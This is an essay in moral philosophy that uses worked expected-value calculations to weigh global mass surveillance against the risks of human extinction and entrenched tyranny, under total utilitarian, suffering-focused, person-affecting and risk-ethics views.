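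On Huemer's figure, 100 trillion people are still to come. A war that killed 99 per cent of people would take about 7.9 billion lives. Killing the remaining 80 million would also prevent those 100 trillion future lives, making the additional loss more than 12,000 times as large. Parfit attributes this reasoning to classical utilitarians such as Henry Sidgwick, who held that the destruction of mankind would be by far the greatest of all conceivable crimes because it would vastly reduce the possible sum of happiness.

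### The break-even ratio

Let *V* be the value of an ordinary long future and *D* the badness of entrenched totalitarianism, with extinction set at zero. If the chance of extinction without surveillance is *p* and the chance of totalitarianism is *q*, the chance of an ordinary future is 1 − *p* − *q*. The expected value of the future is then (1 − *p* − *q*)*V* − *qD*.

Surveillance lowers *p* by *a* and raises *q* by *b*. The ordinary future becomes more likely by *a* − *b*, and tyranny becomes more likely by *b*. The expected value of the future therefore changes by

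(*a* − *b*)*V* − *bD*.

A total utilitarian favours surveillance when this is positive, which happens when

*a*/*b* > 1 + *D*/*V*.

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. It contains a 1 because tyranny replaces a good future as well as being bad in itself. Even if living under the regime were as good as not existing, so that *D* was zero, surveillance would still have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than it raised the risk of tyranny.

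In the worked example, with its invented numbers, *a*/*b* is 10. The verdict then depends on *D*/*V*:

| Life under entrenched tyranny, taken as a whole | *D*/*V* | Break-even ratio | Change in expected value in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| half as good as an ordinary future | −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.95% of *V* |
| no better or worse than extinction | 0 | 1 | +0.9% of *V* |
| as bad as an ordinary future is good | 1 | 2 | +0.8% of *V* |
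| nine times as bad as an ordinary future is good | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| a hundred times as bad | 100 | 101 | −9.1% of *V* |

A total utilitarian favours surveillance by a wide margin if tyranny is as bad as an ordinary future is good, but no longer favours it once tyranny is more than nine times as bad.

The top row covers a possibility that opponents of surveillance rarely discuss, which is that life in a totalitarian state may on balance be worth living. People there still fall in love, raise children and enjoy their meals. If their lives are worth living, *D* is negative, and a total utilitarian might accept surveillance even if it raised the risk of tyranny by more than it lowered the risk of extinction. If life under the regime were half as good as an ordinary future, she would accept an increase of up to two percentage points in the risk of tyranny for each percentage point cut from the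 risk of extinction.

Many readers will think something has gone wrong here. The same feature of the view leads to what Parfit calls the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a population of many billions who all live extremely well. A vast, drab, regimented empire is a political version of the larger population. Parfit looked for a theory of beneficence that would avoid the conclusion and solve his other puzzles about future people, but admitted that he had failed to find one. Someone who rejects the conclusion has a reason to distrust the total utilitarian's verdict on mild tyrannies, but not yet on brutal ones.

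### Putting in the published estimates

The answer depends heavily on which published guess about the risk of tyranny is used. If surveillance raised the risk tenfold from the original 80,000 Hours figure of 1 in 30,000, *b* would be 0.03 percentage points. With *D* equal to *V*, a cut in extinction risk of about 0.06 points would then be enough for a total utilitarian to favour surveillance. That is less than a hundredth of the 6.7 per cent that Ord assigns to engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies together.

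But if surveillance raised the revised figure of 1 in 330 tenfold, *b* would be about 2.7 points and the required cut about 5.4, or four-fifths of Ord's 6.7 per cent. If it doubled Caplan's estimate, *b* would be 5 points over a thousand years, and extinction risk would have to fall by 10 points over the same period, or about one point per century.

The two extremes worked out earlier from these sources and some invented shares lead to opposite verdicts. On the most optimistic estimates of what surveillance would do, *a* is 1.7 points and *b* is 0.3, and a total utilitarian favours it as long as tyranny is less than about 4.7 times as bad as an ordinary future is good. On the most pessimistic estimates, *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 2.3, and she favours it only if life under the tyranny would keep more than 91 per cent of the value of an ordinary future. Hardly anyone believes it would, so she would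 reject surveillance without having to ask whether tyranny is much worse than death.

These comparisons credit surveillance only with preventing extinction, which may be too strict. Parfit's argument assumes that the survivors of the 99 per cent war would eventually restore the population. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept his ethics but question this assumption, using economists' models of fertility. In these models, fertility depends on wages and wealth per person, not on the size of the economy. A nuclear war that killed half the people and destroyed half the factories, houses and machines would leave each survivor with as much capital as before. They would therefore have as many children each as without the war, and the population would always be half as large as it would have been.

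A pandemic is different because it spares buildings and machines. The survivors become richer, as Europeans did after the Black Death. If natural resources limit the population, as Malthus thought, people then have more children until the population recovers. If social norms fix family size, the loss is permanent. In a third model, by the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, higher wages also make time spent on children more expensive. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration of this model, a shock that kills more than about 13 per cent of people eventually reduces the population by an even larger share, though they warn against reading much into the calibration.

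If a loss of 15 per cent of the population were permanent, a total utilitarian would consider preventing it 15 per cent as valuable as preventing extinction. Devastation under Bostrom's milder definition would then matter to her, and *a* would be larger than the extinction figures suggest. But the same adjustment applies to the wars between states that surveillance might make worse. It also depends on models of fertility holding for as long as humanity lasts, and fertility has changed a great deal in the last century.

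### The cost of being watched

So far the calculation assumes that surveillance has no downsides if neither catastrophe happens. In the worked example, the probability of that is about 95 per cent, and billions of people in every generation would then live under the system. They would pay for it, put up with its false alarms, and perhaps become as bland and guarded as Bostrom fears.

In the worked example, with *D* equal to *V*, surveillance gains 0.8 per cent of *V*, and the chance of an ordinary future with surveillance in place is 95.8 per cent. Constant monitoring would therefore cancel the gain if it permanently made ordinary futures about 0.84 per cent worse (0.8 ÷ 0.958).

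That allowance is small. If losing 0.84 per cent of the value of life is like losing 0.84 per cent of one's waking hours, it amounts to about eight minutes a day. Removing the danger of tyranny would raise it only to about ten minutes. So if the system is permanent, a total utilitarian who accepts these numbers should worry more about it making people slightly less happy than about a tyrant seizing it, whereas critics of mass surveillance usually treat tyranny as the main concern.

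The everyday effects could also be positive. Bostrom expects the system to nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes, and people who no longer feared burglary or assault might gain more than eight minutes' worth of well-being. In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer cites the Soviet bloc as evidence that states that spy on everyone have little crime, though he thinks poverty and oppression vastly outweighed this benefit. Some of his readers doubted the statistics. One, whose parents had travelled there, reported almost no violence or theft from individuals but widespread bribery and theft of state property. No society has lived under anything like the High-tech Panopticon, so we can only guess whether its everyday effects would be positive or negative overall.

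The allowance is small only because the harm lasts as long as the benefit. If humanity instead has a million years ahead of it and needs surveillance for a single century, that century is one ten-thousandth of its future. Even if life in that century were so miserable that it had no value, the loss would be 0.01 per cent of *V*, against a gain of 0.8 per cent. A total utilitarian could then justify making one generation suffer a great deal for the sake of its descendants.

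People who are not total utilitarians find this hard to accept, and so do some who take the long-term future seriously. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley observe that the argument from future generations goes further than its defenders usually want, because it also implies that humanity should cut existential risk even if people now alive must make extreme sacrifices. They conclude that democratic governments cannot use it to guide policy. Whether this counts against total utilitarianism is a matter of judgment, since a convinced utilitarian can reply that voters are wrong. But it does show that a government that installed the Panopticon for this reason could not expect its citizens to agree with the reason.

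### How long the danger lasts

Surveillance for a single century would sacrifice little value, but it may not gain much either. Removing one danger secures the whole of *V* only if no other danger destroys humanity soon afterwards. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) shows how much this matters. He starts from a simple model, which he credits to Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. This is only four times the value of one century if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but almost a thousand times if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

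Suppose an intervention cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* times *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, counting the century itself and everything expected to follow. The benefit is the product of the two, *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. Even eliminating this century's risk (*f* = 1) is therefore worth only *v*, the value of one century of human life.

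On this model, halving the risk of extinction from 20 to 10 per cent is worth the same as halving it from 2 to 1 per cent, though most people who fear extinction would expect the first to be worth more. Halving a higher risk raises the chance of survival by more, but a higher risk also means that survivors can expect a shorter future.

An intervention that cuts the risk by the same fraction *f* in every future century is worth much more: *f*/(1 − *f*) times *v*/*r*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the worked example's fall from 5 to 4 per cent is a fall in the risk per century, and that the risk would otherwise stay at 5 per cent for ever. This cut of one-fifth is worth a fifth of a century of human life if it lasts one century, and five centuries if it lasts for ever. Permanent surveillance would therefore be 25 times as valuable as temporary surveillance, before counting the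 drawbacks.

Those costs now matter in the temporary case too. If *D* still equals the value of an ordinary future, the extra danger of tyranny reduces the benefit of one century's surveillance from 0.2 to 0.16 centuries. A total utilitarian would then reject the system if it made life in that century worse by more than about a sixth. That is a far larger allowance than eight minutes a day, but it would not justify making a generation miserable.

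Thorstad considers several ways the stakes could still be enormous, such as later centuries being better than this one or containing more people. If the value of each century grows in proportion to time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century when the risk is 20 per cent and 50 centuries when it is 0.2 per cent. Growth therefore raises the value of cutting risk, but again mainly for those who think humanity is already fairly safe.

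The most promising way is the "time of perils" hypothesis, associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan, which holds that the risk is high now but will soon become very low if humanity survives. If the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1 per cent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares somebody who faces a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with somebody who faces it every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, while the second should probably enjoy the time left.

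Thorstad doubts that the danger will be short-lived. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how this would reduce the risk so much and so quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety because additional consumption matters less to them. Thorstad replies that the worst dangers come from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous. A device for deflecting asteroids from the Earth could also steer them towards it, so Ord and others oppose developing one. Surveillance is also a safety technology that can be dangerous.

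The vulnerable world hypothesis makes it even harder to believe that the danger would be short. People cannot un-invent a black ball, so they would need protection from it for as long as anyone remembered how to make it. Permanent surveillance could be the change that ended the time of perils, and if Bostrom's argument works, it fills the gap that Thorstad finds in Sagan's and Ord's arguments. But a total utilitarian who relies on this has to accept that the burden of surveillance would be permanent, and that one generation could not bear it on behalf of the rest.

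She also has to accept a risk of tyranny that recurs every century. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of extinction is 0.5 per cent per century and the chance of entrenched tyranny is 0.01 per cent. If both risks last for ever, one of the two disasters will eventually happen. The chance that it is tyranny is 0.01 divided by 0.51, or about 2 per cent, far higher than the chance in any one century.

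Permanent surveillance with the same 10 to 1 ratio of extinction risk removed to tyranny risk added might cut extinction risk from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent per century and double tyranny risk to 0.02 per cent. Humanity could then expect about 237 ordinary centuries instead of 195, but the chance of ending in tyranny would rise from 2 to almost 5 per cent. The 42 extra centuries outweigh that added risk unless the tyranny would be worse than losing 1,500 ordinary centuries. If life under the regime were as bad as ordinary life is good, the regime would have to last more than 150,000 years to outweigh the gain.

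A worldwide state that watched everyone might well outlast an ordinary civilization. It would be less likely to go extinct, because its surveillance would also protect it against lone attackers and it would have no foreign enemies to fight. Setting *D* equal to *V* can hide this difference in duration, because it seems to assume only that misery counts as much as happiness. If the tyranny lasts five times as long as the free civilization it replaces, with as many people in it, then *D* is five times *V* even if each century of tyranny is only as bad as an ordinary century is good. For a total utilitarian, greater stability therefore makes a tyranny worse if life in it is bad and better if life in it is good.

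A different objection is that preventing extinction rarely gives humanity anything like *V*. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, an online essay, argues that making the worst futures less likely mostly makes slightly better ones more likely, such as a future in which the last human dies a year later. The essay compares this to a pen that vanishes from a desk during a ten-minute absence. The pen is probably somewhere in the house, though in principle it could be as far away as light travels in ten minutes, which is 180 million kilometres.

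The analogy works against anyone who assumes that the rescued world gets an average future, but less well against Bostrom's case. If the police catch the only person who was about to release a lethal pathogen, the world is left much as it would have been if he had never been born, with no obvious reason for its long-term prospects to be poor. They would be poor if his arrest showed that there were many more like him and that one would soon get through. So the objection mostly repeats Thorstad's point that a rescue is worth little when the danger continues.

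### Is the ordinary future good?

Everything above assumes that *V* is positive. If an ordinary long future would contain more misery than happiness, preventing extinction is a harm, and a total utilitarian should reject a system that mostly prevents extinction, even if it never produces a tyrant. A Sentience Institute essay makes the general point that the priority of reducing extinction risk depends on assuming that human survival has a highly positive expected value.

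Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) give the fullest defence of the assumption in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They add up welfare across all beings, as total utilitarians do, and count animals as well as people. On this view, nearly all the expected value or disvalue lies in futures where humanity settles space, because those contain most of the beings who will ever live.

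They first suppose that the future resembles the present. Most people seem to find their lives worth living. But 93 per cent of farmed animals live on factory farms, probably in conditions that make their lives worse than no life at all, and wild animals, many of which die in pain soon after birth, far outnumber people. In their rough model, spreading today's world across space is good on balance if an animal's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons. It is bad if welfare counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small animals much more weight.

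Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore rely more on an argument about what future people will want. Powerful descendants will be able to shape the world to suit their preferences, which may match what people today would value after careful reflection or concern things people today would regard as neutral. It would be a strange coincidence if those preferences were exactly opposite to today's considered values. Some descendants will deliberately create happiness and hardly any will deliberately create misery, so the balance should be positive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that indifferent descendants could cause great suffering as a side effect, as happened with factory farming. They conclude that the expected future is good on a majority of views that care only about welfare, though not an overwhelming majority.

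Critics point out that people might cause suffering as a side effect, by taking wild animals to other planets or building sentient software that suffers while doing its work. Such beings could vastly outnumber the people who benefited from them. The argument from preferences hardly addresses this, because it shows only that deliberate cruelty is rarer than deliberate kindness. A total utilitarian who thinks that most of the future's inhabitants will be tools that nobody cares about has good reason to doubt that *V* is large. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint, goes further and argues that people appear to be largely or wholly ignorant of whether the long-term future is good on balance. It also finds that, in its strong form, this ignorance makes reducing existential risk less cost-effective than some global health charities.

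Doubt of this kind weakens the case for surveillance because it shrinks *V* but not *D*. Suppose that, in the worked example, *D* equals what *V* would be in a good future. Someone who thinks an ordinary future has a 55 per cent chance of being that good and a 45 per cent chance of being equally bad should give it a tenth of that value in expectation. Tyranny is then ten times as bad as the ordinary future is good in expectation, so the break-even ratio becomes 11 and surveillance narrowly fails. These credences are invented too. Views that put extra weight on suffering would reach the same point with much less doubt.

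Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider the argument that, if humanity survives, its wiser descendants can decide whether to spread through space, and can stop if it would be bad. This could have strengthened the case for surveillance, but they find the benefit small, because the futures with the worst prospects are those in which indifferent or malicious rulers would make the decision. In their model, where the value of the future has a 90 per cent confidence interval from −0.9 to 0.9, the benefit is worth only 0.07. The argument counts slightly against surveillance, since under entrenched totalitarianism nobody who saw the mistake could correct it.

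The future after human extinction may also be worth more than zero. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that another intelligent species might evolve in the hundreds of millions of years that the Earth has left, or that aliens might settle the regions of space that humans would have used. They expect such a civilization to fit human values less well than a human one would. If its expected value were nevertheless half of *V*, the loss from extinction would be halved, and with *D* equal to *V* the break-even ratio would double from 2 to 4. In the worked example, a total utilitarian would reject surveillance if the replacement's expected value exceeded four-fifths of *V*. This possibility is most relevant to disasters such as a pathogen that killed every human but spared other species.

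### Liberty as a means

Opponents often accuse total utilitarians of leaving liberty out of the calculation. Total utilitarians usually reply that they include it, because free people tend to be happier, richer and better at correcting their mistakes. Huemer, who is not a utilitarian but argues here from consequences, says that political freedom has until now been "an almost unmitigated good" and that freer societies have been better off in almost every way. On this view, liberty increases *V*, and losing it adds to both the everyday harm of surveillance and *D*.

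Some of the benefits of liberty take a long time to appear. Parfit says a second group of people would share his view about the 99 per cent war, for reasons that have little to do with happiness. They value the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, and expect the greatest achievements to lie in the future. He thinks non-religious ethics may have the most room to improve, because many people have studied it systematically only since about 1960. A state that decided which ideas people could discuss might end this progress by accident. A total utilitarian has her own reason to mind, since better moral ideas might show her that she has been neglecting some large group of sufferers, as most people once neglected slaves and many still neglect farmed animals.

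One limit of this reply is that freedom's good record comes entirely from a period without black balls. Huemer's explanation for that record is that, until now, individuals could not do very much damage. Anyone who wanted to kill more than a few thousand people had to run a government. The record is therefore weak evidence about how freedom would turn out in a world where one person could kill everybody.

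The other limit is that a total utilitarian values freedom only for its effects. If careful trials convinced her that people under constant monitoring lost less than eight minutes' worth of well-being a day, and that their descendants would keep correcting their moral mistakes, she would no longer object to the monitoring on grounds of freedom.

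## What if preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness?

A total utilitarian can favour surveillance because she thinks happiness in some lives makes up for suffering in others, unit for unit. People with suffering-focused views deny that happiness makes up for suffering at that rate, or at all. They mostly oppose surveillance, because entrenched tyranny is the future with the most suffering. Some also oppose it because they do not regard preventing extinction as a benefit, a reason few other opponents of surveillance would welcome.

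A leading argument for such views extends Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Gustaf Arrhenius described a worse version, the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which compares two worlds. In the first, everyone lives wonderfully and never suffers. In the second, a larger population lives in constant agony, alongside an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If there are enough barely good lives, the second world has the greater total wellbeing, and a total utilitarian must prefer it. Many people who can tolerate Parfit's drab, crowded world find this one unacceptable, because the agony is offset only by a great many small pleasures for other people.

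People troubled by this have responded in four ways. Some multiply suffering by a fixed weight before adding everything up. Some hold that extreme suffering outweighs any amount of happiness. Strict negative utilitarians count only suffering. Others accept the asymmetry, the view that the fact that a life would be miserable is a reason not to create it, but the fact that it would be happy is no reason to create it.

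### Giving suffering extra weight

Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that an ordinary long future holds 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, while entrenched tyranny holds 100 units of suffering and no happiness. Someone who multiplies suffering by a weight *w* values the ordinary future at *V* = 100 − 10*w* and puts the badness of tyranny at *D* = 100*w*. Like the total utilitarian, she favours surveillance when *a*/*b* exceeds 1 + *D*/*V*. In the worked example *a*/*b* is 10, so she is indifferent when *D* is nine times *V*:

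100*w* = 900 − 90*w*, which gives *w* = 900/190, or about 4.7.

| Weight on suffering | Value of the ordinary future (*V*) | Badness of tyranny (*D*) | Break-even ratio | Change in expected value, in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 100 | 2.1 | +0.71 |
| 2 | 80 | 200 | 3.5 | +0.52 |
| 4 | 60 | 400 | 7.7 | +0.14 |
| 4.7 | 53 | 474 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 500 | 11 | −0.05 |
| 8 | 20 | 800 | 41 | −0.62 |
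| 10 | 0 | 1,000 | none | −1.00 |
| 12 | −20 | 1,200 | none | −1.38 |

At a weight of 4.7, nearly five hours of happiness are needed to make up for one hour of equally intense suffering. Many people who have never heard of negative utilitarianism would ask for more than five good hours in return for an hour of severe pain, so this weight isn't extreme.

The break-even ratio climbs so steeply because a higher weight on suffering makes tyranny worse and the ordinary future less worth saving. Above a weight of 10, the ordinary future is worse than nothing, so preventing extinction is bad, and no ratio of *a* to *b* is high enough to break even.

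*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst possible futures, gives the general condition. Preventing extinction is good only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering exceeds one's "normative exchange rate", the amount of happiness needed to counterbalance a unit of suffering. The expected ratio is 10 in the invented numbers. According to the Center, some prominent effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible) have privately put it at a million to one.

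The Center thinks a million is far too high, though it accepts that the ratio is probably above one. One of its reasons is factory farming. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, notes that farmers killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat from 1970 onwards, and about 70 billion by 2020. The Center adds that people avoid thinking about horrors, and that vast suffering could come about in many separate ways, so the chance that at least one happens may be high even if each is unlikely. If the ordinary future held 20 units of suffering instead of 10, the flip point would fall from 4.7 to 3.2, and preventing extinction would become bad at a weight of 5.

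Optimism about the ordinary future strengthens the case for surveillance less than one might expect. If happiness outweighed suffering there by a million to one, preventing extinction would be good on any weight below a million, but the flip point would rise only to about 9, because the tyranny would be as bad as before. Making surveillance safer also raises the flip point, but never past 10. The flip point is 9.1 if *a* is a hundred times *b*, and 3.2 with the optimistic estimates reached earlier, 1.7 points for *a* and 0.3 for *b*. If tyranny involved 1,000 units of suffering, the flip point would be 0.8, so even a total utilitarian, whose weight is 1, would reject surveillance.

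Giving suffering a finite extra weight does not avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who counts suffering five times over must still prefer the world of agony if it contains five times as many barely good lives as would be needed without the extra weight. People who want to avoid the conclusion entirely therefore tend to give suffering an even stronger priority.

### When happiness cannot compensate

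One stronger view is that some suffering is so extreme that no amount of happiness can make up for it. Someone who holds this view compares futures first by how much extreme suffering they contain, and considers happiness only to break ties. Suppose one of the ordinary future's 10 units of suffering is extreme, as are 50 of the tyranny's 100. In the worked example, surveillance makes the ordinary future 0.9 percentage points more likely and tyranny 0.1 percentage points more likely, so expected extreme suffering rises by 0.059 units. She would therefore reject surveillance, however happy everyone else in the ordinary future might be.

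Suppose that ordinary futures abolished extreme suffering, as a good enough civilization might. She would then have no objection to survival, but she would still refuse to raise the chance of tyranny by one in a trillion, even to make extinction impossible. This is hard to believe. Defenders correctly reply that anyone who maximizes expected value has a similar problem, because a tiny chance of an enormous payoff can dominate all their decisions. But this only shows that the problem is common. On the other hand, if surveillance lowered expected extreme suffering by any amount, she would have to accept it, however dull and guarded it made everyone's life.

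A strict negative utilitarian wants only to minimize suffering. With the invented numbers, expected suffering is 9.59 units without surveillance and 9.78 with it. A little over half of the 0.19 increase comes from the added risk of tyranny, and the rest comes from more people surviving to suffer in ordinary ways. She would reject even an incorruptible surveillance system, because cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point adds 0.1 units of expected suffering.

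Few people find this view attractive at first. The philosopher Simon Knutsson gives one reason for holding it in *The world destruction argument* (2019), a paper about the best-known objection to negative utilitarianism. He denies that positive well-being exists. When he examines his own experience, including what people usually call the high points of life, he finds mainly relief, and nothing he would call better than neutral. He admits that other people describe their experiences differently and that he is unsure what more he could say to persuade them. Anyone who is confident of having enjoyed something will find this a weak basis for judging whether humanity should survive.

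The calculation so far treats extinction as painless, but extinction by a deliberately released pathogen would be painful. Whether this matters depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the figure Huemer uses, each of eight billion violent deaths would have to contain more suffering than 12,500 average lives for extinction to cause more suffering than it prevented. If humanity faced a 5 per cent risk of extinction every century for ever, it could expect only about 19 more centuries, or 190 billion lives, and each death would have to contain more suffering than about 24 average lives. A death from a painful disease might conceivably be that bad, given how little severe suffering many lives contain. So Thorstad's doubts about the length of the future weaken both the total utilitarian's case for surveillance and the strict negative utilitarian's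 case against it.

### Lives nobody has a reason to create

The asymmetry concerns only the creation of new lives, so, as DiGiovanni points out, someone can accept it without giving suffering priority over happiness among people who already exist. Such a person would mind very much if eight billion people lost the happy decades ahead of them, but would not mind that their descendants would never be born. This kind of view belongs to a larger family, called person-affecting views, which hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody.

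For her, extinction is bad in the way that any mass killing is bad. If the catastrophe would come within the lifetimes of people now alive, cutting its probability by one percentage point saves 80 million of them in expectation. But surveillance also raises the risk of tyranny. A regime that ruled eight billion people for a thousand years, with lives of eighty years, would govern 100 billion lives, so raising its probability by a tenth of a percentage point puts 100 million more lives under tyranny in expectation. If those lives were worse than no life and each counted as much as a premature death, surveillance would do slightly more harm than good. To break even, it would need to reduce the risk of extinction by 12.5 times as much as it raised the risk of tyranny. If the regime lasted a million years, the same increase in risk would put 100 billion more lives under tyranny in expectation,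 far more than the 80 million saved.

If people under the regime had lives worth living, though, she would not object to their being created, or care that freer people might have lived in their place. She would then favour surveillance, unless the people alive when the regime took over suffered greatly from it.

Ordinary futures are a problem here as well. If one life in a hundred is miserable, a future of 100 trillion people contains a trillion miserable lives, and making it 0.9 percentage points more likely adds 9 billion of them in expectation. Taken strictly, the asymmetry says that these lives count against survival and that nothing about the happy majority counts in its favour. Someone who accepts the asymmetry could instead say that happy lives can compensate for miserable ones in the same population, without ever making it good to create the population. This is a natural reply, because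 otherwise the risk that a child will be miserable would give every couple a reason against having children, and they would have no reason in favour. But it also implies that a regime with enough contented subjects could offset the misery of those it tortured.

### Imposing a risk on people who cannot agree to it

Adding up lives and suffering leaves out who bears a risk and who benefits from it. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, uses the ethics of risk rather than any form of utilitarianism. He assumes that imposing a risk on someone always needs a justification, and that larger benefits to others are not enough to justify exposing someone without their consent to the risk of extreme suffering.

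In his view, imposing a risk is worse when the possible harm is great, the person exposed has not consented, somebody else gets the benefit, and the person who decides is the one who benefits. He gives special importance to whether the benefit is what philosophers call pure, meaning that it does not reduce anything bad. For example, it seems right for a driver taking a badly injured person to hospital to speed a little, slightly endangering pedestrians, to save the passenger from chronic pain, but not to drive the same way to make somebody's pleasure more intense.

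Trying to secure a long and happy future has most of these features. The people who would suffer if things went wrong cannot consent, and the harm could be worse than any so far. They would have had no chance of the happiness, because a good future and a terrible one would contain different people. Knutsson finds something selfish in a group acting to prevent its own extinction partly for its own sake while future people bear the risk.

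He also denies that extinction is a separate kind of disaster. He thinks the deaths matter as deaths, and that ten billion are worse than ten million, but he does not accept that the absence of future happiness is a disaster. He argues that even people who do accept this should generally pursue only those measures against extinction that also reduce the risk of large-scale severe suffering, or at least do not increase it.

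Knutsson does not discuss surveillance, but his test applies to it directly. In the worked example, surveillance doubles the risk of entrenched totalitarianism. If the totalitarian regime would be cruel on a large scale, surveillance fails his test, however much it improves the chance of survival. His limit is a constraint, so there is no break-even ratio to calculate.

Knutsson's constraint has two weak points in this case. First, surveillance offers more than pure benefits, because it would save people now alive from violent death, which Knutsson counts as a personal disaster like a serious illness. That makes it more like the drive to the hospital, where the question is how much danger to the pedestrians is acceptable. Second, leaving people unwatched also exposes them to danger from attackers whom the state could have stopped. Knutsson suggests that omissions may count for less than actions,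 but says that he does not rely on this. Without it, a government that declines to build the system needs a justification too. His constraint settles the matter only for someone who cares more about the victims of a future regime than about the victims of an attack. He gives reasons for that preference (a regime's victims might suffer far longer, in far greater numbers) but does not show that it must always win.

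### What might still recommend surveillance

Surveillance might also reduce suffering by stopping cruel people, but these verdicts consider only how it changes the chances of extinction and tyranny. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann 2020) studies leaders who combine manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. After the 1944 attempt on his life, Hitler ordered the plotters hanged from piano wire and their deaths filmed, and his minister Albert Speer recalled that he had the film shown over and over. Althaus and Baumann fear that advanced technology could let a sadist in power create suffering on an unprecedented scale. If such technology became as easy to obtain as Bostrom's imaginary bomb, private sadists would be a danger too, and someone who cares above all about suffering would have her own reason to want them watched.

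How much they would need to be watched depends on how likely they would be to succeed. Suppose that a private sadist could cause as much suffering as the invented tyranny, 100 units. A strict negative utilitarian would accept the system only if it cut the chance of this by at least about 0.21 percentage points, roughly double what it adds to the chance of tyranny. A cut that large seems hard to achieve. DiGiovanni judges the worst suffering risks much less likely than extinction, and also expects some of them to come from indifference or natural processes, which monitoring for attacks would not stop. For example, a freedom tag would be poorly suited to finding victims who were sentient software.

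Surveillance could also empower the people it ought to restrain. Althaus and Baumann suspect that malevolent people are over-represented among leaders, because they want power more than others do and may be better at getting it. If a malevolent leader gained permanent control of the world, nobody could keep his sadism in check. Althaus and Baumann would like tests for malevolence that candidates for high office cannot fake, since the most dangerous people have enough charm and self-control to pass an interview. A complete record of how somebody behaves in private might be the best possible test. But whoever ran the archive would choose whose record to examine, and Althaus and Baumann warn that a government could brand its opponents as psychopaths. Surveillance would be more useful against malevolence if it covered officials first, as Huemer wants, than if it exempted them.

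Even weakening sadists might not reduce suffering overall. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* argues that measures against sadism usually have other effects. If sadists are also more likely to destroy civilization, removing them might leave more people alive to fight over the future, and some of those fights could cause enormous suffering. This argument is speculative, but so is the hope that weakening sadists would reduce suffering.

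Another reason to accept surveillance is that most disasters would not kill everybody. A pathogen that killed two billion people would cause immense misery and leave six billion to live with the consequences, so a suffering-focused person has strong reason to prevent it. Suppose surveillance also cut the chance of such a catastrophe by five percentage points. At a weight of 5, where surveillance otherwise narrowly fails, the catastrophe would need to add only 0.2 units of suffering, or 2 per cent of the suffering in the ordinary future, to reverse the verdict. For a strict negative utilitarian, it would need to add 3.8 units, or 38 per cent. No single disaster could do that in a future of a million years unless it made the whole of that future worse.

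A catastrophe could increase suffering, because survivors could rebuild with harsher values and more dangerous rivalries. One suffering-focused estimate puts the chance that a large nuclear or biological catastrophe would only delay the settlement of space, not prevent it, at about 80 to 93 per cent. On that estimate, preventing such catastrophes avoids a rebuilt civilization that would probably be somewhat crueller than the present one, but it also makes civilization 10 to 20 per cent more likely to spread and multiply whatever suffering it contains. The estimate's author thought, with little confidence, that the harm from this spread outweighed the benefit of avoiding a crueller civilization, but nobody has good evidence about either effect.

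Finally, extinction might not end suffering. Knutsson notes that if only humans died, there would be more room for wild animals, most of which he thinks fare poorly, and nobody left who might one day help them. The successor civilization that Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider might also bring suffering. In the worked example, the strict negative utilitarian would accept surveillance only if whatever followed human extinction contained more than 19 units of suffering in expectation, nearly twice as much as an ordinary human future. If the chance of a successor civilization were one half, that civilization would have to contain almost four times as much suffering as ours. We have no particular reason to expect that or to rule it out.

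### Why a mild tyranny may not be a suffering risk

In these calculations, a tyranny contains only suffering. Many real autocracies were not like that, and a regime with perfect surveillance might need less violence than they did, because it could stop dissent early and quietly. It might censor books, choose people's careers and forbid all opposition while keeping everyone fed, healthy and reasonably cheerful.

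Such a regime would still be an existential risk, but probably not a suffering risk, because the suffering would not be severe. Even a brutal regime might not cause enough suffering to qualify. A thousand-year tyranny over eight billion people covers 100 billion lives, roughly as many as have been lived in human history, and history also includes enormous animal suffering. Caplan's world government, which needs to last only a thousand years, could therefore be as cruel as Stalin's and still fall short of the definition. A tyranny would qualify more easily if it lasted for millions of years or spread to other planets.

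An event can also be a suffering risk while costing humanity hardly any of its potential. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a future with 10³⁵ happy beings in which some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. There is only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, but the total number is large enough to make the event a suffering risk. A free civilization that spread through space could therefore be a suffering risk even if a dictatorship confined to one planet was not. Someone who cares only about avoiding the worst suffering might prefer the dictatorship.

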